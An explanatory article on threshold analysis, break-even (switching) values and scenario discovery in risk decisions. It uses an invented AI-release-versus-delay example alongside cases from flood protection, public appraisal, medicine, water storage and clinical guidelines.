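# Threshold analysis and scenario discovery: finding the assumptions that change a risk decision

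## Why the largest uncertainty need not change the decision

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's results respond to changes or errors in the numbers and assumptions that go into it. Analysts mostly use it to rank these inputs, by varying each one and treating those that move the result most as the most important. Threshold analysis and scenario discovery are related methods with a narrower purpose. Someone choosing between actions uses them to find which input values, alone or together, would make a different action better. The inputs that matter to the decision can differ from those that rank highest, because an input may account for nearly all the uncertainty in a forecast without changing which action is best.

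A standard decision model has a set of actions, uncertain inputs, and a rule that scores each action for any given set of inputs. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, write the score as u(X, a), where a is the action and X stands for all the uncertain inputs. The best action has the highest expected score, which is the average over all the values X might take, weighted by their probability.

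When there are only two actions, the better one has the higher expected score, so the choice depends only on the difference between the two scores. Anything that adds the same amount to both does not affect the choice. *Sensitivity analysis of normative economic models* (Pannell, 1997) lists this difference among the results an analyst might track while changing the inputs. A later guide on the blog Pannell Discussions (2008) advises modellers to return to the question behind the analysis before choosing a result to track. Modellers can easily skip this step because most models have an obvious headline output, which is usually a total.

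### The delay example

Consider an invented case. A company has finished training an AI model and must either release it now or release it after six months of safety work. None of the figures describes a real company or model; they are round numbers that make the arithmetic easy to follow. The net gain from delay, D, is

D = p · r · (1 − ℓ) · H − C

| Input | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability of a severe incident if the company releases the model now | 2% |
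| r | Share of that probability that the delay removes | 0.4 |
| ℓ | Share of the reduction lost because a rival releases a similar model | 0 |
| H | Harm from a severe incident | $50bn |
| C | Benefits forgone during the delay | $0.3bn |

Releasing now carries a 2% chance of $50bn in harm, an expected harm of $1bn. The safety work lowers the probability to 1.2%, saving $0.4bn in expectation. ℓ reduces this saving to account for the possibility that a rival releases a similar model in the meantime and its product causes the incident anyway, but the reduction is zero at baseline. Subtracting the $0.3bn in forgone benefits gives D = +$0.1bn, so delay is slightly better.

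Total losses also include background losses, B, from fraud, break-ins and accidents involving AI systems already in use. Suppose B is between $20bn and $80bn, and is the same whether or not the company waits. Expected total losses are then B + $1.0bn under immediate release and B + $0.9bn under delay. If B is $20bn, the totals are $21.0bn and $20.9bn; if it is $80bn, they are $81.0bn and $80.9bn. The totals roughly quadruple from one end of the range to the other, but the difference between the two options stays at $0.1bn.

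An analyst who ranked inputs by their effect on total losses would miss this. Suppose p is uniformly distributed between 1% and 3%, B is uniformly distributed between $20bn and $80bn, and the two are independent. B then accounts for more than 99.9% of the variance in total losses under immediate release. An analyst following the ranking would spend the research budget on B, where no finding could change the choice. Yet p, which contributes almost nothing to the variance, can reverse it. At p = 1%, the saving from delay falls to $0.2bn, D becomes −$0.1bn, and the company should release now.

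B cancels only if it is the same under both actions, which is a fairly strong assumption. Suppose the new model would have helped defenders stop some of the background fraud, so that delaying it raises B slightly. If B is $20bn, an increase of 0.5% wipes out the advantage of delay, and if B is $80bn, 0.125% is enough. B would also matter to a decision maker who cared more about each extra billion once losses were already large, because the score would no longer be a simple sum. So before setting a big uncertainty aside, an analyst has to check that the actions being compared do not change it.

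Variance is the right measure for some decisions. Suppose a government wants to set aside a reserve that matches total losses, and the penalty for missing grows with the square of the error. Straub and colleagues show that for a decision of this form, the variance ranking and the decision ranking are identical. B is then the input to study, even though the same input, with the same range, is irrelevant to the company's decision.

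### What it takes for an input to matter

In Switzerland's search for a place to bury nuclear waste, geologists compared three sites on several criteria, including the chance that erosion would expose the repository within a million years. One uncertain input was the rate at which the rock is rising. Straub and colleagues found that this rate contributed heavily to the variance of the result at all three sites, and that faster uplift raised the probability of exposure at each. But one site, Nördlich Lägern, had the lowest probability of exposure whatever value they gave the uplift rate, so the rate's information value was zero.

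Information value is the expected gain from learning an input's true value before choosing. MOGP Emulator's *Discussion* of the subject, part of the documentation for a statistics package, states that uncertainty about an input is irrelevant when the best decision is the same for every value of that input. In the Swiss model this held for every uncertain input, which implied that more research on any of them would not change the preferred site. The result covers only erosion, one of 13 criteria in the site selection, and relies on ranges that the modellers drew from expert judgement.

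Conversely, an input that has no effect on the outcome of the preferred action may be the one most worth learning about. The same paper has a textbook example with three flood-protection systems that cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. Once expected flood losses are added, the middle one is cheapest overall. The strength of the €13 million system does not affect losses if the €15 million one is built. Yet it has the highest information value of all the inputs whose uncertainty research could reduce, about €459,000, against €81,000 for the strength of the middle system. If the €13 million system turned out to be stronger than expected, the builder would switch to it and save money. An analyst who tested only the €15 million system would miss this possibility.

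An input's importance depends on how much a changed decision is worth, as well as how often the input changes it. In the flood-protection example, learning the typical size of the flood load would change the decision slightly more often than learning the strength of the cheap system (37% of the time against 36%), but it is worth about €120,000 less. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, criticized the usual measures for medical decision models because they counted only the likelihood of a changed decision. Pannell concludes that when choosing wrongly costs little, the recommendation may be to do either, and that when a mistake in one direction costs far more than a mistake in the other, it becomes "if in doubt, do X".

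An uncertainty's importance also depends on how close the decision is to a tie. Straub and colleagues studied a basin on the Bavarian stretch of the Danube that would cost about €42 million and cut expected flood losses by about €48 million, with future losses discounted at 2% a year. Uncertainty about indirect damage explained roughly a third of the variance in the net benefit, and resolving it was worth up to €215,000. When they lowered the discount rate to 1%, the expected net benefit rose from about €7 million to nearly €28 million. Resolving any of the 14 uncertain inputs was then worth practically nothing, because none of them could plausibly make the basin a bad investment, even though their shares of the variance had not changed. The value of resolving them peaked at a discount rate of about 2.5%, where the basin just breaks even. These figures come from an unfinished study and a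 simplified yes-or-no choice about one basin, but the mechanism applies generally.

In the delay example, D is close to zero, so halving p reverses the choice. If H is $500bn instead of $50bn, D rises to +$3.7bn. Halving p then lowers D only to +$1.7bn, so the decision is the same whether p is 1% or 2%.

### Deep uncertainty

Calculating the value of information requires a probability for every value an input might take. Often nobody can supply these probabilities, or several people can but their figures conflict. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), a summary of RAND Corporation research, uses the term deep uncertainty for situations in which the people involved in a decision lack, or cannot agree on, either the probabilities of future events or a model that links actions to their outcomes. The climate paper *Robustness to Model Uncertainties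 Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) adopts a similar definition and connects it with the older idea of Knightian uncertainty, in which the probabilities are unknown. Climate analysts can list many plausible futures but generally cannot say how likely each one is relative to the others.

The probability p in the delay example is of this kind. The company has no record of past releases of the same model from which to count incidents, and its advisers may disagree about how a severe incident would happen. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes how risk management changes as people know less. People who can foresee the possible paths list them and attach probabilities. Those who can foresee only the next step have to explore, and those who know even less may concentrate on preparing for outcomes.

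Risk analysts usually forecast conditions, choose the best action for that forecast, and then test how sensitive the choice is. *Scenarios Emergent!* (Lempert, 2017) compares this with the reverse order, in which analysts start with a proposed strategy, find the conditions under which it does badly, and adapt it. Their first question is then "what would have to be true for another action to be better?" instead of "what is the probability?"

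That question is easier because it requires much less agreement. Suppose three advisers put p at 5%, 1.8% and 1%, and will probably never settle on a figure. D is +$0.7bn on the first adviser's estimate and +$0.06bn on the second's, so both recommend delay even though their estimates of p differ almost threefold. Only the adviser at 1% would release now. The advisers can therefore set aside the difference between 1.8% and 5% and spend their time on evidence that would help them decide between 1% and 1.8%. Identifying which difference matters requires only the formula for D, with no probability distribution over p.

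RAND's work on terrorism insurance shows the difference in practice. In 2007 the United States Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers, and wanted to know if it would save or cost taxpayers money. The answer depended partly on how much a future Congress would compensate uninsured owners after an attack, which nobody could predict. According to Lempert and colleagues, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed no compensation and concluded that the guarantee would be costly. RAND let compensation range from 0 to 100% of uninsured losses and ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain inputs. It found that two inputs best distinguished the cases where the guarantee saved money from those where it did not: the likelihood of a very large attack and the level of compensation. If the two agencies had assumed almost any level of compensation other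 than zero, they would have reached the opposite conclusion. Legislators therefore needed to judge only whether zero compensation was realistic, not predict how much a future Congress would pay, and many people found zero unrealistic. Congress renewed the guarantee, though the claim that the analysis contributed significantly to the debate comes from RAND itself.

The reversed question still depends on the model, which is also deeply uncertain. If the formula for D leaves out something important, working backwards from it will produce a precise answer to the wrong problem. Readers must also still judge probabilities. A reader who dismisses p = 1% as implausible has made such a judgement, perhaps a less informed one than an expert would have made. Pannell accepts this trade-off for many decisions: the analyst leaves the decision maker to weigh the probabilities, but can offer an analysis that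 the decision maker will understand and believe.

### Break-even values and capability thresholds

An input's break-even value, or switching value, is the value at which two actions are equally good when all other inputs are held fixed. Setting D to zero and solving for the input gives this value. Threshold analysis means finding such values and then judging whether the true inputs could lie beyond them.

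AI companies also use "threshold" to mean a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers safeguards under a company's policy, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. That level stays fixed until the company revises its policy, whereas a break-even value is calculated and changes whenever any other input changes. If the benefits forgone in the delay example doubled to $0.6bn, D would fall to −$0.2bn and the company would do better to release now, even though the model's abilities were unchanged. Crossing a capability threshold may well be evidence that p or H is higher than people had thought, and that can change the decision. But release and delay are not necessarily equally good at the level named in the policy.

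A break-even value is simple because it holds every other input fixed, but that is also its weakness. Delay is still better if only p changes to 1.6% or only C changes to $0.35bn, but if both change, D is slightly negative. When several inputs can vary, the combinations at which D is zero form a decision boundary, a line or surface along which the two actions tie. When there are a dozen or more inputs and no formula to solve, analysts use simulation. In robust decision making, RAND's procedure, they run a plan through thousands of futures, each a complete set of input values, and record where it falls short. In scenario discovery, they search those records for a short description of the futures in which the plan fails, often with an algorithm called PRIM. In the insurance study, a statistical search of this sort reduced 17 uncertain inputs to the two that Congress had to argue about.

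## Break-even values for one assumption at a time

Finding a break-even value usually takes only a few lines of algebra. In the delay example, the difference between the two actions' scores is D = p · r · (1 − ℓ) · H − C. Setting it to zero and filling in the baseline values for everything except p gives

p × 0.4 × $50bn = $0.3bn

The break-even value, p*, is therefore $0.3bn divided by $20bn, or 1.5%. Delay is better than immediate release only if the probability of a severe incident is above 1.5%. The adviser who put p at 1% would therefore choose immediate release, and the other two would choose delay. The same steps give a break-even value for each of the other inputs.

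| Input | Baseline | Break-even value | Change needed | Delay is better if the input is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, probability of a severe incident | 2% | 1.5% | −25% | higher |
| r, share of that probability removed | 0.4 | 0.3 | −25% | higher |
| H, harm from an incident | $50bn | $37.5bn | −25% | higher |
| C, benefits forgone | $0.3bn | $0.4bn | +33% | lower |
| ℓ, share of the reduction lost to rivals | 0 | 0.25 | undefined | lower |

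The break-even fall is 25% for each of the first three inputs because D depends on them only through their product. The last row shows that delay stops being worthwhile once rivals' releases cancel more than a quarter of the risk reduction.

Sometimes the equation has no usable solution. If a severe incident cost only $10bn, D would be −$0.22bn, and r would have to reach 1.5 to bring D to zero. Safety work cannot remove more than 100% of the risk, so no finding about its effectiveness could by itself justify the delay.

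The analyst must then compare these values with the evidence. PHARMAC, New Zealand's drug-funding agency, tells its analysts in *Sensitivity Analysis* to base an input's plausible range on the scientific literature, expert opinion or some other scale that people regard as plausible. Suppose the AI company forecasts C from the sales of its existing models and trusts the forecast to within 10%. C then lies between $0.27bn and $0.33bn, so it cannot reach its break-even value of $0.4bn and reverse the decision. The company has no such record for p. If credible estimates run from 0.5% to 5%, the break-even value of 1.5% is well inside that range, so p could reverse the decision.

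### Why percentage changes mislead

A common shortcut is to rank inputs by the percentage change each would need to reach its break-even value, without considering the evidence. The Open University's *Modelling sensitivity analysis*, part of a course on investment appraisal, teaches this method using the example of a company that plans to invest £1m in a new product. Revenues start at £300,000 in the first year and reach £600,000 by the third. Costs are 25% of revenue, and tax is 28% of what remains. With future cash discounted at 10% a year, the investment has a net present value (the value today of everything it will earn, minus what it costs) of about £36,000.

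The net present value falls to zero if the tax rate rises to about 30.5% (9% above its starting value), if costs rise to 27.6% of revenue (10.5% above), or if the discount rate rises to about 11.3% (nearly 13% above). The tax rate needs the smallest relative change, so the course calls it the most sensitive of the three and advises managers to monitor the most sensitive inputs closely.

That describes the spreadsheet correctly but is poor advice about the investment. A company can look up its tax rate, and governments usually announce changes in advance, but the costs of a product that nobody has made yet could easily overrun by 10%. The ranking also covers only the inputs someone chose to test. Revenue was not among them, although a 3.5% shortfall every year would wipe out the gain.

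In the delay example, the shortcut ranks p, r and H joint first because each needs a 25% change to reach its break-even value. C is next, at 33%. p and C therefore seem similarly concerning, although only p could plausibly reach its break-even value. The shortcut cannot rank ℓ, because ℓ starts at zero and no percentage change would raise it to 0.25.

The percentages also depend on how the analyst expresses an input. If the model used the probability of *no* severe incident, which is 98% at baseline, the break-even value would be 98.5%, a change of only about 0.5%. That input would move to the top of the list, far ahead of r and H, even though the decision and the evidence had not changed.

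Judging the distance by eye has the same weakness. *Single Outcome Sensitivity Analysis*, in the manual for the decision-modeling program TreeAge Pro, compares a risky investment with a bank deposit paying 5%. The investment becomes less attractive as one probability rises, and the two options tie when that probability is 0.17. The manual compares this threshold with two best estimates, 0.25 and 0.3, and concludes that "perhaps the model is not sensitive" to the uncertainty. But the model's range for this probability is 0 to 0.5, and about a third of that range lies below 0.17. If the range reflects what people believe, the choice is quite sensitive to the probability.

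Percentage changes are a reasonable way to compare break-even values when all the inputs are uncertain by about the same proportion. Otherwise, the analyst should list each break-even value beside the plausible range for its input and mark the values that fall within their ranges.

### The treatment threshold in medicine

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, turned this into a calculation of break-even probabilities. In the simplest version the doctor can only treat or not treat. Let q be the probability that the patient has the disease, b the benefit of treating someone who has it, and h the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment then has an expected advantage of

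q · b − (1 − q) · h

Setting this to zero gives q · b = (1 − q) · h, and solving for q gives

q* = h / (h + b)

The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above q*, which medical writers call the treatment threshold.

Suppose a treatment raises the chance of survival by 8 percentage points in patients with the disease and lowers it by 2 points in patients without it. The treatment threshold is 2 / (2 + 8), or 20%. If 100 patients each have a 30% chance of disease, treating them all would save 2.4 lives and cause 1.4 deaths on average, so a doctor can be right to treat a patient who probably does not have the disease. If the chance were 10%, treatment would save 0.8 lives and cause 1.8 deaths.

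The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit, so the doctor can use any unit, provided it is the same for both. This is useful when people agree that missing a case is about four times as bad as treating a healthy patient, but not on how bad either is in absolute terms.

Often the doctor can also order a test. Pauker and Kassirer derived two break-even probabilities of disease for this case, the lower "testing" threshold and the higher "test-treatment" threshold. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the testing threshold. The doctor should treat without testing if it is above the test-treatment threshold, because disease is so likely that a negative result would probably be wrong or the test would not be worth its risk. If the probability is between the two thresholds, the doctor should test and treat only patients with a positive result.

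In the same invented case, suppose a test detects 90% of patients with the disease, gives a false positive for 10% of those without it, and itself lowers the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points. Compared with doing nothing, testing raises the chance of survival by 7.2 points for a patient with the disease, lowers it by 0.2 points for a patient without it because of false positives, and lowers it by another 0.2 points for everyone. Testing breaks even with doing nothing when q is about 5%, and with treating everyone when q is about 62%. The original threshold of 20% is still where treating and not treating tie, but testing is better than both there.

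### Switching values in government appraisal

British officials use the same calculation in public spending proposals. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which government departments must follow for significant ones, defines a switching value as the value a key variable would have to reach for an option to stop being value for money. Officials should calculate switching values for at least their preferred option and present them with the results.

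HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a supplement to that guidance, includes a worked example for an invented scheme called Willow. The scheme needs an initial investment of £2,000,000. Over its lifetime it brings benefits worth £3,540,000 and running costs of £958,000, both in present values. The net value is zero when the investment is £3,540,000 − £958,000 = £2,582,000. The investment could therefore cost about 29% more than planned before Willow's measured costs exceeded its benefits. Officials can also find this break-even value without algebra by trying different numbers in the spreadsheet until the net value reaches zero.

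Whether 29% is a comfortable margin depends on how far similar projects have exceeded their cost estimates. Officials tend to underestimate costs, and HM Treasury requires them to correct for this using their own organisation's record, or standard figures if they have no such evidence. For the capital costs of an unusual civil engineering project, the standard upper figure is 66%. If Willow were such a project and nobody had yet made the correction, an overrun large enough to reverse the result would be well within the expected range. Equipment cost is much less of a concern. HM Treasury's worst scenario for Willow raises it by 40%, which still leaves a net value of £432,000. On the same figures, it would have to rise by about 155% to bring the net value to zero.

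The break-even value also depends on what the option is compared with. HM Treasury suggests solving either for the point where the net value turns negative or for the point where another shortlisted option becomes more attractive. These two points can be far apart. In another of its invented examples, expanding a pollution clean-up team has a net value of £55m and banning the pollutant has a net value of £45m. An extra £55m of costs would bring the clean-up team's net value to zero, but an extra £10m would make the ban equally good on this measure.

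PHARMAC considers threshold analysis useful when an input has no settled value, such as the price of a medicine before negotiations are complete. But to find the highest price worth paying, analysts need to know how much the agency would pay for a given improvement in health, and PHARMAC has no fixed figure for this. If a medicine adds half a year of healthy life, its break-even extra cost is $20,000 for a funder willing to pay $40,000 per healthy year, and $30,000 for one willing to pay $60,000.

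### Benefits that nobody can price

Governments also use break-even values for benefits that they cannot express in money. HM Treasury suggests that officials calculate how much such a benefit must be worth to make the proposal's net value positive, and then explain whether past evidence makes that figure likely. In the pollution example, the ban would attract about 5,000 more visitors to the coast each year than the clean-up team would, but HM Treasury leaves these visitors out of the net values. Ignoring the other differences between the two options, the extra visits would have to be worth £10m for the ban's net value to match the clean-up team's. Over ten years, the standard period for appraising a regulation, that is about £240 per visit after discounting.

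Most people can judge whether a day at the beach is worth £240 more easily than they can value cleaner water along a coastline. The £240 figure is rough because HM Treasury attaches a margin of £5m to each net value, so the true gap between net values could be anywhere from nothing to £20m.

In the United States, the equivalent rules for regulations are in the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, federal agencies should carry out a threshold or break-even analysis when effects they cannot quantify are likely to be important. They should work out how small the unquantified benefits could be, or how large the unquantified costs would have to be, before the rule's net benefit fell to zero. The Biden administration replaced this version in 2023. *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed in January 2025, directed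 the budget office to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the earlier one. Kenkel describes the order as having made that change, so the 2003 version is now in force.

Agencies can use break-even analysis for rare disasters, where they may have a figure for the damage but none for how much a rule would reduce the risk. Suppose a security rule costs $100m a year and is meant to prevent an attack that would cause $20bn of damage. The rule breaks even if it lowers the annual probability of the attack by half a percentage point. Analysts who can't estimate the actual reduction can still check whether half a point is possible. If the annual probability is only 0.2% without the rule, the rule would not pay for itself even if it prevented every attack.

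### Several break-even values, and missed ones

An input can have more than one break-even value even when there are only two actions. For example, suppose a mine costs £100m to open, earns £245m a year later and costs £147m to clean up the year after that. At a discount rate of 0%, the mine loses £2m. At 20% it gains about £2m, because the higher rate shrinks the clean-up bill more than the earlier revenue. At 50% it loses £2m again, because the revenue is now heavily discounted too. The mine breaks even at 5% and 40%, and is worth opening only at rates between them. An analyst who tested only 0% and 50% would see the same loss at both and might conclude that the discount rate did not matter. In some models of a pause in AI development, the rate of safety progress also has two break-even values.

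Software such as TreeAge Pro can make the same mistake. The program divides an input's range into intervals, calculates each action's score at the ends of every interval, and draws straight lines between these points to estimate where the best action changes. TreeAge's *Threshold analysis* explains that if the same action is best at both ends of an interval, the program assumes it is best throughout. The program can therefore miss a switch to another action and back within the interval. The manual says this could happen even with 100 intervals and that users cannot avoid the problem entirely.

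The program can also report a switch that never happens. If the best action changes from A to B and then to C within one interval, the program compares only the two ends and reports a single change from A to C. In the numerical case of Pauker and Kassirer's problem above, withholding treatment is best when q is 0% and treating is best when q is 100%. A program that compared only these two points would report one switch, at 20%, and miss the real ones at 5% and 62%, so a doctor who relied on it would never order the test.

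The usual remedy is to divide the range more finely and see whether the answer changes. In TreeAge Pro, users can set how curved they expect the relationship to be, and the software starts with smaller intervals if they expect more curvature. Plotting the score of every action across the whole range also helps, since a reader can often see a curve turning back towards zero. When the model is a formula, the analyst may be able to rule out the problem. In the delay example, D changes in a straight line as any one input changes, so it can cross zero at most once.

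### False precision and "that looks high"

Break-even values often look more exact than they are. A spreadsheet will show many decimal places, however rough the inputs. TreeAge Pro stops searching once it has located a break-even value to within a tolerance set by the user. An example in its manual has a tolerance of 0.1 and a reported value of 0.391, but wrongly places the true value between 0.381 and 0.401, which are the limits for a tolerance of 0.01. The correct limits are 0.291 and 0.491.

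A finer search removes only the numerical error. The 1.5% in the delay example still depends on the other inputs. If the safety work removes 30% of the risk instead of 40%, p* rises to 2%, the same as the company's baseline estimate of p. PHARMAC warns that testing one input at a time can hide interactions like this and understate the overall uncertainty. Rounding helps a little, but recalculating the break-even value under a few other plausible assumptions and reporting the range is better. A full answer requires changing several inputs together.

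A more tempting mistake is to treat the break-even value p* as evidence about p, the actual probability of a severe incident. Calculating p* shows only how high p must be for delay to be the better choice. If p* is 1.5%, someone who favours immediate release might dismiss delay because 1.5% seems high for something that has never happened. That is an estimate of p, made without supporting evidence and after seeing which answer would settle the argument. The claim that 1.5% is so low that the true risk must exceed it has the same fault.

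How large a number seems also depends on how it is presented. A 1.5% chance of disaster may sound remote for one release, but over 20 independent releases with the same risk, it amounts to about a 26% chance of at least one disaster, which sounds alarming. An advocate can also choose which input to solve for. "Delay is worthwhile only if an incident would cost more than $37.5bn" and "delay is worthwhile unless rivals cancel a quarter of its benefit" come from the same equation, but readers may react to them differently.

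Analysts can guard against this by asking for estimates of the input before anyone has calculated its break-even value, preferably from people who do not know which answer favours which action. They can then publish the break-even values for all the inputs together, each with its plausible range and the source of that range. For p in the delay example, the source might be a record of incidents after earlier releases, adjusted for differences between those models and the new one. If the only source is a few opinions ranging from 0.5% to 5%, analysts cannot yet tell whether p is above or below 1.5%.

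## Combinations of assumptions that reverse the decision

Several estimates are usually wrong at once, and their combined errors can reverse a decision even when no single error would. In the delay example, suppose p is 1.7% instead of 2%. D falls from +$0.1bn to +$0.04bn, so delay is still better. If p stays at 2% but rivals cancel 15% of the risk reduction (ℓ = 0.15), D is again +$0.04bn. With both changes, D is 1.7% × 0.4 × 0.85 × $50bn − $0.3bn, or −$0.011bn, so releasing now is better.

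Each change can be measured as a share of the distance between the input's baseline and its break-even value. Here p has fallen by 0.3 of the 0.5 percentage points needed to reach break-even, and ℓ has risen by 0.15 of the 0.25 needed. Each change covers 60% of the distance, so the shares total 120%. If the difference between two actions' scores were linear in the inputs, the decision would reverse exactly when the shares totalled 100%. This rule is only approximate because D multiplies its inputs together. With p at 1.7% and ℓ at 0.1, the shares total exactly 100%, but D is still slightly positive, at $0.006bn.

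### The boundary for two inputs

To find every combination of p and ℓ at which the actions tie, set D to zero and leave both inputs as unknowns:

p × (1 − ℓ) × $20bn = $0.3bn

p*(ℓ) = 1.5% / (1 − ℓ)

This curve is the decision boundary for the two inputs. Delay is better at any point above it.

| ℓ, share of the reduction lost to rivals | p*, break-even probability of an incident |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50% |
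| 0.10 | 1.67% |
| 0.15 | 1.76% |
| 0.25 | 2.00% |
| 0.50 | 3.00% |
| 0.70 | 5.00% |
| 0.90 | 15.00% |

The curve steepens as ℓ rises. If the highest credible estimate of p is 5%, no credible value of p justifies delay once rivals cancel more than 70% of the benefit.

The value of ℓ also determines which disagreements about p affect the decision. The company's three advisers put p at 5%, 1.8% and 1%. When ℓ is zero, only the choice between 1% and 1.8% matters, because the break-even probability lies between them. At ℓ = 0.3 the break-even probability rises to 2.1%, so 1% and 1.8% lead to the same decision and 5% leads to the other.

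When all five inputs can vary, the boundary is the surface on which p · r · (1 − ℓ) · H = C. It can't be plotted, but points on it are easy to calculate. If p, r and H are each about 7% too high and C is about 7% too low, the two actions tie. If only one input were wrong, a tie would require an error of 25% in p, r or H, or 33% in C.

### Finding the nearest point

A boundary contains infinitely many combinations, so analysts often look for the one closest to their best estimates. For p and ℓ, this means choosing the pair that minimises

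√[ ((p − 2%) / s₁)² + (ℓ / s₂)² ]

subject to p × (1 − ℓ) = 1.5%. The constraint keeps the search on the boundary, and s₁ and s₂ are scales that make the two movements comparable. Without them the answer depends on the units.

| How the analyst measures distance | p at the nearest point | ℓ at the nearest point |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs as fractions, unscaled | 1.50% | 0.00 |
| p in percentage points, ℓ as a fraction, unscaled | 1.91% | 0.22 |
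| Scaled by 1 percentage point for p and 0.5 for ℓ | 1.73% | 0.13 |
| Scaled by 1 percentage point for p and 0.1 for ℓ | 1.51% | 0.01 |

The first two rows describe the same model and beliefs. When p is a fraction, a fall of half a percentage point counts as only 0.005, so the search changes p and keeps ℓ fixed. When p is in percentage points, the same fall counts as 0.5, so the search changes ℓ instead.

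The usual remedy is to divide each movement by how far the input could plausibly be wrong, as in the last two rows. This removes the arbitrary effect of units, but the analyst must still judge how wrong each input could be. An analyst who thinks ℓ could easily reach 0.5 will worry about moderate errors in both inputs, while one who thinks ℓ could hardly exceed 0.1 will worry almost exclusively about p.

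These distances also treat the inputs as unrelated. With everything else at baseline, the two actions tie when p × H = $0.75bn, for example at p = 1.73% and H = $43.3bn, each about 13% below baseline. Whether both baseline estimates could be too high at once depends on why they are uncertain. If the main uncertainty is how capable the model is, p and H would fall together, because a weaker model would make incidents both rarer and milder. But if the uncertainty is about what counts as a severe incident, a looser definition would raise p and lower the average harm, so it is much less plausible that both are low.

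A distance that allows for this is

d² = (z₁² + z₂² − 2ρz₁z₂) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the two departures from baseline in standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between the inputs. Suppose the standard deviation of each is 20% of its baseline. The point above is then 0.95 standard deviations away if p and H are unrelated, 0.75 if their correlation is +0.6, and 1.5 if it is −0.6. The boundary is in the same place each time, but in the last case the point is twice as far away as in the second.

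### Crossover points for a water-storage decision

Analysts of environmental projects often have a model and a preferred option, but no agreed ranges for the inputs. Guillaume, Arshad and colleagues (2016), in *Robust discrimination between uncertain management alternatives by iterative reflection*, offer a method for cases where it is difficult or undesirable to specify the uncertainty beforehand. They call a point on the decision boundary a crossover point. Guillaume's *Crossover point scenarios* describes the steps. The analyst sets provisional limits for each input, beyond which a tie between options would not matter, and software then finds crossover points while varying one, two or many inputs. The analyst considers whether each combination could occur, revises the limits, the model or the options, and runs the search again. Seeing a specific combination can prompt experts to share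 knowledge they would not have thought to mention when asked for a range.

*Assessing the Feasibility of Managed Aquifer Recharge for Irrigation under Uncertainty* (Arshad, Guillaume and Ross, 2014) applied the approach to cotton farms in the lower Namoi valley of New South Wales, where farm dams lose 35% to 50% of their water to evaporation. A farmer could store 200 megalitres of floodwater in a dam, let it soak into the aquifer from a shallow basin, or inject it through a well. On the best estimates, the basin was worth 11% more than the dam and injection 64% less.

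The study first varied inputs one at a time to find the values at which the basin and the dam break even. It then let 11 inputs vary together and searched for the break-even point nearest the best estimates. To measure how far away a point was, it calculated each input's change as a share of the distance from its best estimate to its limit, and took the largest share.

| Input (Australian dollars) | Best estimate | Break-even value alone | Value at the nearest joint crossover point |
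|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping cost per megalitre | $35 | $53.63 | $37.22 |
| Basin capital cost per megalitre | $363 | $466.69 | $393.82 |
| Share of water lost underground | 5% | 11% | 6% |
| Cotton price per bale | $538 | $475.64 | $532.30 |
| Faba bean price per tonne | $348 | $229.52 | $344.52 |

If only one input changed, pumping costs would have to rise by 53% or cotton prices fall by 12% to remove the basin's advantage. When all the inputs changed together, it was enough for pumping costs to rise by about 6%, capital costs to rise by about 8% and cotton prices to fall by 1%, with small changes in the others.

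This result depends heavily on the limits. The two costs and the two crop prices each moved about 1.2% of the way from their best estimates to their limits. The percentage change in capital cost was eight times that in the cotton price because capital cost had an upper limit of $3,000, more than eight times its best estimate. Inputs such as the evaporation rate may also have moved, although Arshad and colleagues treat them as having stayed at their best estimates. Moving 1.2% of the way to its limit would take evaporation from 40% to about 39.6%, which their table would round to 40%.

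They considered it unlikely that all these changes would happen at once, partly because they expected cotton prices to hold steady or rise. This is not very reassuring, because any exact combination of 11 values is practically impossible, including the best estimates themselves. The relevant risk is the chance that the true values lie anywhere beyond the boundary, which could be large when the boundary is this close. Their practical advice, which does not depend on that chance, was to run field trials to find sites where water soaks in quickly and little of it is lost. A farmer can check these conditions before paying for a basin.

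### How much bias would change a clinical guideline

Clinical guideline panels often have to choose among many treatments using trials that each compared only a few. Network meta-analysis combines such trials into one consistent set of estimates. Any trial may be biased, for instance because patients knew which treatment they were getting. Panels commonly rate the quality of evidence with the GRADE system, but the rating does not show whether poor evidence affects the recommendation.

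Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis*, instead calculate how far each result would have to change before a different treatment came out best. In their model, the combined estimates respond in a straight line to changes in the trial results, so the rule about shares of margins is exact. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the changes that would each make a particular rival tie with the best treatment, and β₁, β₂ and so on are the actual biases, the two treatments tie when

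β₁/u₁ + β₂/u₂ + … = 1

Suppose a bias of 1.0 in either of two trials alone would reverse the recommendation. If both trials share a flaw that biases them equally in that direction, a bias of 0.5 in each is enough. If the bias in one trial favours the recommended treatment and the bias in the other favours the rival, the two biases partly cancel.

The main example in *Threshold Analysis as an Alternative to GRADE for Assessing Confidence* (Phillippo, Dias and colleagues, 2019) is social anxiety, with 41 treatments, 100 studies and 84 direct comparisons between treatments. Group cognitive behavioural therapy combined with the drug phenelzine had the largest estimated effect, reducing symptoms by 1.68 standard deviations more than placebo. The smallest change that would displace it from first place was 0.46 standard deviations, in one comparison with another treatment. Individual cognitive therapy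 would then have come first. Only five of the 84 comparisons had thresholds below 0.8 standard deviations, so the panel could concentrate on those five instead of grading all 84.

Phillippo and colleagues also tested biases that many studies might share. The trials would have to have overstated the benefit of every psychological treatment by at least 1.54 standard deviations to change the recommendation. An error that large would mean that most of those treatments were harmful. For drugs, including treatments that combined drugs with therapy, an overstatement of 0.67 standard deviations would change the recommendation. The researchers considered that larger than any plausible shared bias, and found the recommendation robust to combinations of the two biases as well.

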